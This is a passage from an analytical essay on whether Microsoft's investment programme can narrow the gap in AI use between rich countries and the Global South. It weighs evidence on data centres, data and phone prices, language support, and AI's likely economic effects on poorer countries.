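Together they would add just under two points. If people in newly covered areas went online only as often as others within range of a network in sub-Saharan Africa, the internet goal would add 0.3 points instead of 0.9. Microsoft had also reached many of these people before 2026, so some of the effect is already in its figures. Trained teachers could spread AI use to their pupils, but the measure excludes anyone under 15.

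No part of the programme is designed to bring electricity to homes. Any remaining improvement would have to come from data centres, better language support or changes unrelated to Microsoft's plan.

The gap could also narrow because growth in the North slows. Misra and colleagues found that AI use in most rich countries levelled off between 25% and 45%, and suggested there might be a ceiling under current conditions. Ireland, France and Norway were all close to 50% by the second quarter of 2026, สำนักข่าวอินโฟเควสท์ reported, so that ceiling has already moved. If rich countries eventually run out of new users, the South will catch up to some extent with or without Microsoft's programme.

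### Do local data centres increase AI use?

*Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (2026) describes how African businesses and researchers lose time and money by relying on servers abroad. But someone asking a chatbot for help with a letter hardly notices where the server is.

Comparisons between countries show no clear effect of data centre capacity on AI use. The United States and China have 86% of the world's capacity, according to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*. Yet the United States ranked only 21st in AI use in early 2026. Arab News' *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026) gives China's rate of use as 16.4%, which was below the world average.

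Some smaller countries without a Microsoft cloud region had higher AI use than larger countries with one. In the first half of 2025, AI use was 25.4% in Jordan and 25.1% in Costa Rica, compared with 16.7% in Mexico, 15.6% in Brazil and 14.2% in India. Jordan's output per person is less than a third of Mexico's, so income doesn't explain Jordan's higher use either.

Microsoft similarly argues that a country can reach high AI use "even without frontier-level model development or data centers", but the countries it presents as proof, the UAE, Singapore, Norway and Ireland, are poor examples. Microsoft runs cloud regions in all four, and data centres use more than a fifth of Ireland's electricity.

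A before-and-after comparison is more useful. Microsoft opened its regions in Indonesia and Malaysia in May 2025. Neither country is among the 15 where AI use grew fastest between then and early 2026, but Laos, Mongolia, Vietnam and Cambodia are, and Microsoft has no region in any of them. Saudi Arabia climbed from 30th to 25th place in the second quarter of 2026, the biggest rise of any country according to IT之家, before Microsoft's region there opened. (Google and Oracle already had regions in the country.)

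South Africa has had Microsoft cloud regions since 2019. IT-Online reported that AI use there rose from 21.1% to 23.1% in early 2026. That is a relative increase of 9.5%, almost the same as in the Global South as a whole.

Data centres may still be useful. Less than a year is a short time for a bank or ministry to move its systems and build something new. Microsoft's measure counts visits to 19 AI services, so it would miss a farmer who gets advice through a bank's app that runs on Azure. Free chatbots also need a lot of computing power, so more capacity lets companies offer them to more people, though it doesn't have to be in the user's country.

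### What else could raise AI use?

#### Cheaper phones and data

India shows how strongly people respond to lower data prices. Reliance's Jio entered the mobile market in September 2016 with free data and then charged very little for it. India had about 390 million internet subscriptions at the end of that year and about 600 million two years later. Other things changed during that time too, but no training scheme has had an effect on that scale.

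AI can make the internet cheaper to use. In 2025, Daniel Björkegren and colleagues reported on 469 teachers in Sierra Leone who used a chatbot through a messaging app for 17 months. A typical web page used about 3,000 times as much data as a chatbot's answer. Including the cost of running the AI, an answer cost 87% less than loading a web search result. The teachers used the chatbot more often than web search for help with teaching. For people who pay for every megabyte, a text chatbot on a messaging app may be the best way to access AI, and it doesn't need a local data centre.

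Phones are a bigger expense. African mobile operators have been trying since 2025 to bring a 4G smartphone to market for $30 to $40. At $40 each, phones for 530 million people would cost about $21 billion, less than half of Microsoft's $50 billion. Microsoft couldn't simply spend the money on phones instead, because it expects data centres to earn a return and would be giving the phones away. But a programme designed only to increase the number of AI users would look quite different.

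#### Free subscriptions in India

The free subscriptions that OpenAI and Google began offering Indians in late 2025 ought to be a good test of price.

Microsoft's data show no dramatic jump in India's AI use. India is not among the 15 countries with the fastest growth up to early 2026, all of which grew by at least 24.6%. Its AI use started at 14.2%, so it can have reached at most about 17.7%. India's growth could therefore have been somewhat above the Global South's average of 18%, but not close to South Korea's 43%.

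The offers may still have had a large effect that Microsoft's data doesn't show. Many Indians would have used them on phones, and Microsoft estimates phone use from computer use. The offers also upgraded products that people could already use for free, so they probably encouraged existing users to do more with AI rather than attracting many new ones. OpenAI's first free years were due to run out in November 2026. Data on how many people then pay, go back to the free version or stop would be a much better test of how price affects use than the number who signed up.

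#### Better language support

In *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries*, Misra, Zamir and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the effect of language from that of poverty. They compared countries whose dominant language is low-resource with similar countries whose dominant language is not. The raw rates of AI use were 9.9% in the low-resource-language countries and 21.3% in all other countries.

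After adjusting for income, electricity, internet access and age, language lowered AI use by an estimated 2.1 percentage points. Without this disadvantage, use in the countries with low-resource languages would have been about 20% higher, with an uncertainty range of 4% to 38%. Few countries were suitable for comparison, equivalent to only about 21 after weighting. There was no sign that the language gap narrowed or widened between 2024 and 2025.

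Language could affect AI use more than estimated. Benin counts as a high-resource country because its official language is French, while neighbouring Burkina Faso counts as low-resource. In Microsoft's data, both countries have the same figure for AI use, a regional average. Such pairs lower the estimated effect of language.

Removing the language disadvantage would still raise the South's average only slightly. The method excludes the South's largest countries because it counts Chinese as a high-resource language and Hindi, Bengali and Indonesian as medium-resource ones. If a quarter of people in the South lived in low-resource countries, a gain of 2.1 points there would raise the South's average by about half a point, which would still be excellent value for the price of a few language datasets.

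The evidence from countries where AI has become better at the local language is encouraging but mixed. Japan's AI use grew by 34% between the first half of 2025 and early 2026, and the best models' scores on Japanese professional exams had risen from about 51% to over 90% across successive generations. Microsoft attributes this growth partly to better language skills and partly to new national policies. But El Salvador, Belarus and Russia are also among the 15 fastest-growing countries, and AI was already good at Spanish and Russian. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) notes that most research on language and chatbots relies on laboratory tests or unrepresentative samples, so nobody knows precisely how much a better model changes people's habits.

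### Would wider use lead to catch-up growth?

For poor countries to catch up as Smith and Crampton hope, they would have to use AI as much as rich countries do and also gain more from it in proportion to their economies. Most economists who have studied the question expect rich countries to gain more, at least at first.

In 2025, Eugenio Cerutti and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) modelled AI's effect on the world economy. They found that AI could raise growth in advanced economies by more than twice as much as in low-income countries. Their model takes account of which industries a country has, how ready it is to use AI, and its access to data and technology. Improving readiness and access, which is roughly what Microsoft's programme tries to do, would reduce the difference but probably not eliminate it.

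The main reason is the kind of work people do. The IMF earlier estimated that AI could affect about 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 26% in low-income countries, where many people farm or trade on a small scale. If the same share of workers in affected jobs used AI and benefited equally, a low-income country would gain less than half as much as a rich one. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026), which covers 141 countries, also finds that the most advanced AI affects national economies very unevenly.

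Smith's comparison with electricity has some historical support. Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri studied the spread of technologies over two centuries and found that new inventions reached poor countries sooner and sooner. But people there used them less intensively than people in rich countries, and that difference grew. In their model, these patterns explain about 80% of the growth in the income gap since 1820. This suggests that how much people use AI may matter more than how many have tried it.

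Access alone can also fail to improve people's lives. Kenneth Lee, Edward Miguel and Catherine Wolfram arranged cheap or free electricity connections for households in randomly chosen communities in rural Kenya. They found no meaningful effect on income, health or education in the medium term. Many families couldn't afford appliances that would have made the connections more useful. AI needs less equipment, but a farmer who learns from it which fertiliser to use still needs the money to buy the fertiliser.

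#### The case for larger gains in poor countries

The best argument that the Global South could catch up is that AI can supply expertise where it is scarce. In 2025, Robert Korom and colleagues, some of them at OpenAI, tested an AI assistant across nearly 40,000 patient visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi. Clinicians who had it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Patients did not report significantly better recoveries, so it is uncertain whether the assistant improved their health. Still, a tool like this could do more good in a clinic without a doctor than in a well-staffed European hospital.

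The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* recommends that developing countries adapt "small AI", meaning affordable tools for specific tasks, to local languages and needs. It also stresses that weak management and institutions limit what a country can gain from AI. Data centres and AI courses can't fix these weaknesses quickly.

People in countries with low AI use also use it differently. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) finds that they use Claude more for programming and less for education, science and business. Even for similar tasks, they are more likely than people in leading countries to hand over the whole job instead of working through it with the AI. This may save more time but teach the user less. These are early users of one product, so their habits may not last as AI spreads.

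#### Outsourced services

Countries that sell office work to foreign companies have the most to lose. India has a large IT services industry, and call centres and similar businesses in the Philippines employ about 1.9 million people. These jobs have helped both countries grow, and AI can now do much of that work.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer support workers, most of them in the Philippines, as their employer introduced an AI assistant. The workers solved 15% more problems per hour on average, and inexperienced workers improved by much more. Catch-up might look like this, with AI helping new workers perform more like experienced ones. But the assistant, which dates from 2020 and 2021, only suggested replies. Today's systems can handle many customers without a human, so the company might no longer need new workers.

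In October 2025, World Bank economists reported that job advertisements in South Asia for the white-collar occupations AI could most easily replace had fallen by about 20% relative to other occupations since ChatGPT's release. AI may not have been the only cause, since technology companies had also hired too many people during the pandemic.

Cheaper software could increase demand for it and so protect jobs. Microsoft points to the United States, where the number of software developers rose 8.5% in 2025 to a record of about 2.2 million and kept growing in early 2026. But India could still lose jobs if American companies use AI to do work themselves that they used to send abroad. Andersson Lipcsey describes a similar risk in manufacturing, where automation could lead companies to bring production home and invest less in poorer countries.

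India's exports of software and related services were worth about $224 billion in the year to March 2025. A fall of 2% would cost the country about $4.5 billion a year, roughly what Microsoft plans to invest there each year.
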